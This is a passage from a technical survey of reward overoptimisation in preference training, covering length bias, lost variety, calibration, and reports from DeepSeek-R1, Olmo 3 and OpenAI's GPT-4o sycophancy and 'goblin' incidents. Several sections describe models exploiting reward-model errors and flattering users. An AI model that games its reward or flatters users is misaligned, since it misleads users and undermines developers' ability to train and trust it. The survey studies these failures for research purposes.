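$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining data}} \log \pi(z).$$

The new term rewards the policy for giving a high probability to ordinary pretraining text, *z*. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. As the last column shows, the term recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag and much of it on the other two. It helped less when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, the SQuADv2 score stayed about four points below GPT-3's, and the DROP score reached only 15.2.

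A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for the pretraining term. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed that term, computed the penalty relative to GPT-3 itself, and raised its coefficient, beta, as high as 2, a hundred times the usual value. The reward on held-out prompts fell sharply, and performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered. Performance probably didn't recover because the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how the model handles other text.

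The losses grew with further training. In PPO-ptx runs of twice the original length on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with three random seeds, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. So the pretraining term may slow the decline without stopping it.

### Longer answers

Preference training also tends to make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of PPO's gain in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: human choices between answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). They then sorted the answers from before and after PPO by length, into bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the rewards within each bin, where any remaining gain could not come from a shift to longer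 answers.

Another PPO experiment used no reward model. The reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, which was set above the starting model's average.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bins (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| Win rate over starting model, ordinary PPO (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
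| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. The win rates come from simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the length-only reward did, yet the picked answers won only 48% and 52% of comparisons respectively. Training for length must have changed the answers in other ways, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

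Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but hardly changed the length on the other two datasets. On all three datasets, the resulting answers lost to answers from ordinary PPO more often than they won.

DPO also tends to produce longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. Preferred responses averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the dialogue data, compared with 38 and 35 in the summaries. DPO's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and even longer at lower beta.

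A rough calculation shows how such a small gap can have a large effect. Suppose that response lengths are normally distributed and that each extra token adds a small fixed amount to the reward, whatever the response's other qualities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, preferred responses are then longer than rejected ones by about that amount times the variance of the lengths. The exact RLHF solution lengthens the average response by the same product divided by beta. The dialogue gap of 3.9 tokens therefore becomes 39 extra tokens when beta is 0.1, and 78 when beta is 0.05, enough to double the average length. This is an example of the extremal Goodhart effect.

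*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's loss is partly responsible for long answers because its optimisation is sensitive to length. With a modified loss, answers were 10 to 40% shorter and performance improved.

Park and colleagues instead added a length term to the DPO loss:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

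where |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response. If the preferred response is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the choice, and the policy learns less from the pair. Models trained this way at low beta wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.5, with win rates up to 20% higher. They had also moved further from the reference model, so length accounts for only part of the drift.

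Correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* applied the same correction to a 2.8-billion-parameter model at different KL divergences, and the win rate still rose and then fell. The correction may have made the decline worse.

The same researchers measured how much of the variation in implicit reward, across a policy's own answers, length alone could explain. The share was higher in smaller models and in policies that had stayed closer to the reference model. This result and the finding that answers get longer as beta falls can both be true. A policy allowed to move further from the reference model writes longer answers but also changes in many other ways, so length explains a smaller share of a larger change. The researchers hypothesise that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on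 the simplest feature available, which is often length.

### Less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, had models write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. To measure variety, they converted each summary into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distance between pairs, where zero means that all the summaries say the same thing. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family, this distance was 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after RLHF. Another measure, based on distinct phrases, fell from 0.79 to 0.07.

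The average distance between summaries of different posts, taking one summary per post, was 0.73 both before and after RLHF. The model still wrote a different summary for each post, but it wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post. Smaller OPT models and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model also lost a little variety across posts. Best-of-16 with the same reward model mostly kept that variety, so the reward model alone does not explain the loss.

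A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further and generally made the summaries worse, although Kirk and colleagues had expected it to preserve variety. When beta, the weight on this penalty, is large enough, the exact RLHF solution is the reference model, with all its variety, so the result probably reflects how PPO trains rather than the objective itself. It also means we can't assume that variety falls steadily as optimisation gets stronger. Their first tests on general instructions showed no meaningful loss of variety, though their measures suit short texts better than long answers.

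More recent models show an extreme form of the problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose at random among equally likely options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the top option's log-probability was more than 14 nats above the next, making it over a million times as likely. The models could describe the right distribution when asked. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that this collapse worsens at every stage of post-training.

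### Preference data or algorithm

There are two competing explanations for the lost variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss to the KL penalty in preference-learning algorithms, which makes a model overweight majority opinions. The same amplification occurs in the sycophancy example, where a 56% preference for agreeable answers became 92% of the optimal policy's answers. The paper proposes splitting the penalty into two parts so that a developer can control the policy's variety separately from its closeness to the reference model.

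Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the preference data. They argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias, and they report finding it in preference datasets. One can represent the bias as a bonus of κ times the log of the reference model's probability, added to the true reward *r*. The exact solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\kappa/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

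If three stories are equally good and the reference model writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a policy without the bias keeps these proportions. With κ and beta both at 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the most common story's share rises to 66%. Lowering beta to 0.02 raises the exponent to 6 and the share to 95%.

The two explanations are therefore compatible. Without typicality bias, the algorithm's objective does not reward narrowing the choice between equally good answers. But the effect of the bias depends on κ divided by beta, so even a weak preference for familiar answers can remove most of the variety under strong optimisation.

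Narrow data can come from sources other than human annotators. Olmo 3's preference data came largely from other models, so annotators' tastes can't be the direct cause of any variety lost in its DPO stage. Supervised data can also narrow what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

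### Which stage narrows the output

Comparing a finished chat model with its pretrained version shows the combined effect of several training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separates these stages by testing 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. The Think line learns to reason before answering, and its supervised data came from two teacher models. The Instruct line answers directly, and its supervised data came from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table shows changes in the average distance in meaning between outputs, as a percentage of the pretrained model's average.

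| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO reduced variety much more in the Instruct line than in the Think line, probably because the Think line had little left by then. This contradicts work cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine where variety disappears. Their comparison supports this but does not isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct line started from the Think line's fine-tuned model. They also tested each stage only at the strength the models' developers had chosen.

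Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93% of the variety. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the training apparently did little to the models' story writing. On that task they kept almost all of the variety, but a judge model preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time.

Stories from the finished Think and Instruct models beat the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. However, their 16 stories for each prompt amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9 for the pretrained model. A check for repeated phrases would have missed this loss, because the Think model's stories used more varied phrases than the pretrained model's even though their content converged.

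Preference training is meant to remove some variety. A model that used to give five different answers to a sum and now gives only the right one has improved. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct outputs only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format, 83% of the loss in variety remained. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest came from eliminating wrong programs. Stories and opinions have no answer key, so this split isn't possible for them. But when a user asks for a random choice, giving the same answer every time is plainly a failure.

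### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, but the RLHF and DPO objectives do not have this property.

The sharpening that reduces variety can also raise accuracy while making calibration worse. Suppose that, on a set of questions with two possible answers, the reference model gives one answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If the model samples its answers, it is right 58% of the time, and its average confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the answer it gives, is also 58%. An exponent of 2, as in the story example, raises the 70% probability to 84%. Accuracy rises to 64%, but average confidence rises to 74%.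 With an exponent of 6, average confidence is about 99%, but accuracy is only 70%.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The version also trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and supervised versions were better calibrated. *BaseCal* (2026) finds that post-trained models in three families were less well calibrated than their pretrained versions on questions with free-form answers. In one of these families, Olmo 2, several post-training methods all worsened calibration, so DPO is not the only cause.

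*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested Llama 2 and its RLHF-trained chat version on paraphrases of the same questions. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. Averaging over the paraphrases did little to improve the pretrained model's calibration, because its answers to each version of a question were already well calibrated.

None of these comparisons varies beta, so they don't show whether calibration worsens with optimisation pressure in practice as it does in the example. They may also confuse the effect of training with that of the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, where they tend to open with words like "Certainly". According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are significantly more confident in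 an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. The same paper also gives a cause of overconfidence unrelated to preference data. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing.

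## What developers report from training runs and products

Companies that build large models can watch for these failures both during training and after release. Their reports are the best evidence of whether the failures occur in the largest models and get past pre-release checks. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because each company chooses which failures to describe. Companies also usually diagnose the failures themselves, without publishing a comparison run in which only the suspected cause differs.

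### A helpfulness reward that DeepSeek limited to 400 steps

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. The company first used GRPO to train a version called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with verifiable rewards for correct answers in the required format. It avoided neural reward models for this work because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation.

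A program can't check whether an essay or a piece of advice is good, so for R1 itself the team also trained a reward model for helpfulness. The preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, which judged each pair of answers four times. To reduce bias, the team randomised the order of the answers, kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score, and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar across the 66,000 pairs. The reward model scored only R1's final answer, not the reasoning before it.

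Even so, the reward rose during training while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. An appendix documents this in one paragraph and one graph. DeepSeek says the policy exploited systematic errors in the reward model, and that performance fell on tasks that need complex reasoning.

The graph fits that explanation but does not prove it. The reward model's training pairs contained no reasoning questions, so a programming score doesn't measure what this reward was meant to improve. The same curves would appear if the policy got better at answering everyday questions but lost some programming skill, much as InstructGPT lost some reading comprehension during PPO training. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in which a reward for reasoning in a single language slightly lowered coding performance. The team kept that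 reward because it made the output more readable. Distinguishing reward hacking from this kind of trade-off would require human judgements of the everyday answers at several points in the run, or at least some examples, and the appendix gives neither.

The KL penalty only weakly constrained the policy. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, its coefficient was 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so drift could accumulate. The second stage kept most of these settings.

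The team instead limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". R1-Zero, whose rewards came from programs that checked its answers, had trained for 26 times as many steps as those 400.

The finished model did not show the decline. Over the whole second stage, its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. But these figures are weak evidence that 400 steps was a safe limit. The first 1,300 steps concentrated on reasoning tasks such as programming, so they could have raised the Codeforces rating by more than the last 400 lowered it. The rise on Arena-Hard is also difficult to interpret. V3 had judged the training pairs using that benchmark's prompt format, so the reward model was trained to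 imitate a judge much like the benchmark's own.

For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. It describes longer reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge.

### How many preference pairs helped Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for Olmo 3, its family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports experiments that changed one part of the training at a time, which makes its account much easier to check than a company's description of a single run.

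In Olmo 3's training, DPO comes after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most preference pairs combine a response from a large Qwen 3 model with a worse response from a small one. The team used DPO mainly to improve abilities such as mathematics and programming, since imitation had stopped helping. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter development model on the preferred responses alone, its average on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, paired with the worse ones, instead raised the average to 72.9. This agrees with the Delta Learning experiments, which involved some of the same researchers.

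The contrast between the two responses in each pair mattered more than their quality. For the Instruct models, which answer without reasoning first, the team tried to modernise an older dataset by using newer models to write the responses and GPT-4.1 to judge them. The new data gave an average of 55.4 on nine benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for the old data. Most of the newer models were good, so the preferred and rejected responses hardly differed. The average rose to 57.4 when the team had weak models write some of the responses and always used the worst one as the rejected response. Combining these pairs with the ones from the large and small Qwen models raised it to 60.4.

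Adding more of this data raised scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, until the model had trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more pairs did not help or lowered the scores. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, were still improving at that point.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more preference data improved the reward model and raised the policy's peak. In DPO, each extra pair also means more training of the policy. Olmo 3's training used 128 pairs per step, so the peak came after roughly 600 to 800 steps, within a single pass over the data. Olmo 3's decline resembles the one in the Pythia experiments on Reddit summaries, but it appeared during the development of a released model. A biased judge cannot explain the pattern on ZebraLogic, which has an answer key. Different abilities peaked at different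 points, so no single stopping point was best for all of them.

Ettinger and colleagues therefore treat the number of pairs as a setting to tune, together with the learning rate, and choose the combination that does best on their development benchmarks. They leave beta fixed at 5. This looks like a far stronger constraint than the usual 0.1, but their loss divides each implicit reward by the length of the response:

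$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right).$$

A beta of 5 in this formula has the same effect as a beta of 0.01 in ordinary DPO when both responses are 500 tokens long, and as a beta of 0.001 when both are reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens.

The final runs used 150,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, 200,000 for the larger Think model and 260,000 for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. All three numbers are above the range in which scores on AlpacaEval 2 and ZebraLogic had peaked. The final mixtures differed from the data in that experiment, so scores may have peaked with more pairs, or the team may have accepted small losses on some tasks for gains on others. The effect of a mixture was also hard to predict. For example, adding more programming prompts lowered scores on programming benchmarks.

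Because the checkpoints are public, other researchers can train the same model further. *GroupDPO* (2026) starts from the supervised checkpoint of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model and trains it with a variant of DPO that learns from groups of eight responses. In one run with beta at 2, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 38.2 at an early checkpoint to zero at the last, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. With a supervised term added to the training loss, the drop between the earlier checkpoint and the last was between 0.8 and 4.1 points at four values of beta. The fall to zero happened with a different loss and different settings from those Olmo 3's developers used, so it doesn't mean that their own run was close to collapse.

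### What happened to Olmo 3 after DPO

The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter Think model at its later training stages. The last two columns come from the same reinforcement-learning run, which the team continued after the first release and published as Olmo 3.1. IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps |
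| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

DPO improved chat, mathematics and programming but made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Its IFEval score fell by 3.3 points, well above the standard deviation of about 0.9 between repeated evaluations. Reinforcement learning more than reversed that loss but also removed the whole gain on AlpacaEval 2.

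This last stage has its own form of overoptimisation. Ettinger and colleagues dropped its KL penalty and say that this does not lead to overoptimisation. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on following precise instructions, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell as its IFEval score rose. Mixing in mathematics, programming and general chat prevented this. They think the mixture helped because a language model judged the chat answers, which kept them well formed. Reward in each area rose less with the mixture than with training on that area alone, but benchmark results were as good or better. They suggest that varied training leaves less room for reward hacking.

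DPO was still worth including. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through DPO averaged 74.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 71.9 for one that had not, though the team ran each version only once. DPO made the model's outputs less random. Even so, when allowed up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the model solved more of them after DPO than before, so in this case the lower randomness did not narrow the range of problems it could solve.

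The team's preference data also favoured longer responses. In a fifth of the pairs from the large and small Qwen models, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and pairs judged by GPT-4.1 had nearly the same bias. For the Instruct models, the team therefore filtered the chat data so that the two responses differed by no more than 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics benchmarks, where length helps. But colleagues who tried both versions almost always preferred the one with shorter answers, so the team chose it. After reinforcement learning, it also performed better.

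### User approval as a reward for GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, which had 500 million weekly users. The update had done well in tests, but the impressions of OpenAI's own testers conflicted with those results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

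For such updates, OpenAI runs reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of rewards, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

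A made-up example shows how a change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below an honest one, and the reward from user ratings scores it 0.5 points above. The flattering answer then scores 0.1 points lower overall if user ratings make up a quarter of the total weight, but 0.1 points higher if they make up half. The table shows how often the exact RLHF solution gives the flattering answer if both answers start out equally likely.

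| Weight of user ratings | Flattering answers at beta 0.1 | Flattering answers at beta 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% |

Stronger optimisation almost eliminates flattery with the first set of weights and makes it nearly universal with the second. So stronger optimisation moves the behaviour further in whichever direction the reward favours. OpenAI describes changing the reward and gives no sign of having trained harder than before, so the incident is at least as much a failure of reward choice as of optimisation pressure.

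The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. It generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The ratings were the same kind of data as the new reward, so a policy that had learned to win approval would do well on them whether or not its answers were better. The experiments with simulated judges have the same weakness when the gold model shares the proxy's errors.

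Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers had to choose between the testers' doubts and the positive results, and decided to launch.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

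OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

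The quick return to normal is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but the rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't show which one was responsible. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, no reward weights and no results from a run with only one of the changes. It described its diagnosis as an early assessment and said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The explanation based on user ratings is still plausible, since laboratory studies had already found that people sometimes reward answers that agree with their mistaken beliefs.

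### A rewarded style that spread to other answers

A year later, OpenAI published a more detailed investigation of a much less serious problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often, mostly as metaphors. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, when it was looking into complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

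Mentions of the creatures rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

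The instruction to be playful could explain some of this, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. Its staff used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Because the compared outputs were for the same task, the result is unlikely to merely reflect tasks that invite such metaphors. The percentage measures how widespread the bias was, not how much it raised the reward.

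This is a clear case of a proxy reward with an unintended preference. OpenAI wanted playful language, but the reward also favoured one particular form of it, and training made that form much more common than anyone had intended. The same joke came back too often, but a person judging one answer at a time had little reason to object, because a single mention was harmless and could even be charming.

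Such a habit would hardly show up in the usual measures of training. If training raises the share of responses containing a word from one in 10,000 to one in 100 and changes nothing else, the KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.04 nats. Benchmark scores would not change either, because a creature in a metaphor doesn't make a mathematics answer wrong. OpenAI contrasts the habit with faults that cause a sudden drop in test scores or a spike in a training measurement. Employees and users noticed the repetition themselves.

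The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only when the prompt asked for that style. OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures grew during training by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy prompt as in outputs with it. Such spread is possible because a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. Weaker optimisation would probably have reduced the number of goblins, but it would also have taught less of the style that OpenAI wanted. Like the GPT-4o incident, this was as much a failure of reward choice as of optimisation pressure, with the added problem that the habit spread to prompts where the reward did not apply.

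The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples for later models. If the reward has made goblins more common in those outputs, the next model learns to imitate them before its own reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

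OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's answers fell. This confirms that the personality was producing many of them, but it does not show how the reward affected the model, because GPT-5.4 had already finished training. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data.

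These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is strong evidence that the habit could persist without the prompt that first encouraged it. It does not separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI did not publish a version of GPT-5.5 trained without one or the other. Employees had noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it.

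## Trials of remedies

The developers in these reports mostly dealt with the failures by limiting how long they trained, changing the data or removing a reward. Researchers have also tried to repair the reward model, the labels and the DPO loss. Their trials also test what causes overoptimisation. For example, if combining several reward models stops the decline, the harmful errors must differ between models.

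### Several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same preference data. These differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and in the order of the data, so an error that arises by chance in one should be missing from the others. The simplest way to combine their scores is to take the mean. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score instead. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

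$$R = \bar R - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2,$$

where *R*_i is the score from model *i*, R̄ is the mean of the *k* scores, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some made-up scores show how the three rules differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted (λ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decent answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
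| Bad answer that one model overrates | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If one model overrates an answer, taking the mean of the scores can rank that answer above a decent one, but the other two rules rank the decent one higher. None of the three rules helps when all five models make the same mistake.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-*n* and up to 12,500 samples, gold reward never declined under either cautious rule, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy. Final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. These figures compare results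 at the largest number of samples, so part of the gain reflects the single model's decline, which a developer could also have avoided by using fewer samples.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, gold reward still declined with both cautious rules, though by less than with a single reward model. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped the decline without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance substantially.

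Disagreement among the five models helps explain the result. The variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised the mean on noisy labels, but only about 20% with the uncertainty penalty. This suggests that PPO had been exploiting errors that some of the models made and others did not.

### Errors that the reward models share

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model have too much in common, so they pretrained T5, a family of Google language models, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

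The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but differed a lot on the outputs that optimisation selects. Two reward models with separate pretraining ranked different outputs first among 16 candidates more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining also gave excessively high scores to one another's top-ranked outputs, which suggests that the five reward models in the earlier experiment were less independent than they could have been.

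The minimum or median of several reward models' scores can mean little, because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model, and one model's scores may all be higher than another's by an arbitrary amount. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that keeps each pair's scores near zero.

Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-*n* on Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models, the chosen summaries beat those of the supervised model in 85.3% of comparisons with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five that did not. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the reward models' errors. Ensembles also did better when judged by Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences,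 but with this judge there were more cases in which RLHF lowered the win rate as KL divergence grew.

The researchers then looked for habits that training had made much more common. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dialogue data contained lists, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them. After RLHF against the five-model ensemble, the share was roughly 50%, and three of the five reward models led to the same result when used alone. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leave less room for mistakes.

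Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the examples on which the models disagree, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the models' average reward. If that average is biased, adding more models doesn't help.

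Averaging more reward models soon brings little further benefit when they share much of their error. If half of the variance of each model's error is common to all of them and the other half is independent, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and averaging infinitely many removes only 50%.

### Filtering what the reward model can use

Another approach is to give the reward model less information to misuse. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, blame overoptimisation on features that happen to correlate with people's choices in the training data but have little to do with quality. Their reward model first turns each response into a short numerical description *s*, with random noise added, and computes the score from *s* alone. The loss is

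$$L = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + c\,\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x, y_w)\,\|\,N\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x, y_l)\,\|\,N\big)\Big),$$

where *r*_w and *r*_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, *N* is a standard normal distribution and *c* sets the strength of the filter. The new terms charge the model for every nat of information that *s* carries about a response. A feature therefore survives only if it improves the prediction of people's choices by enough to cover its cost.

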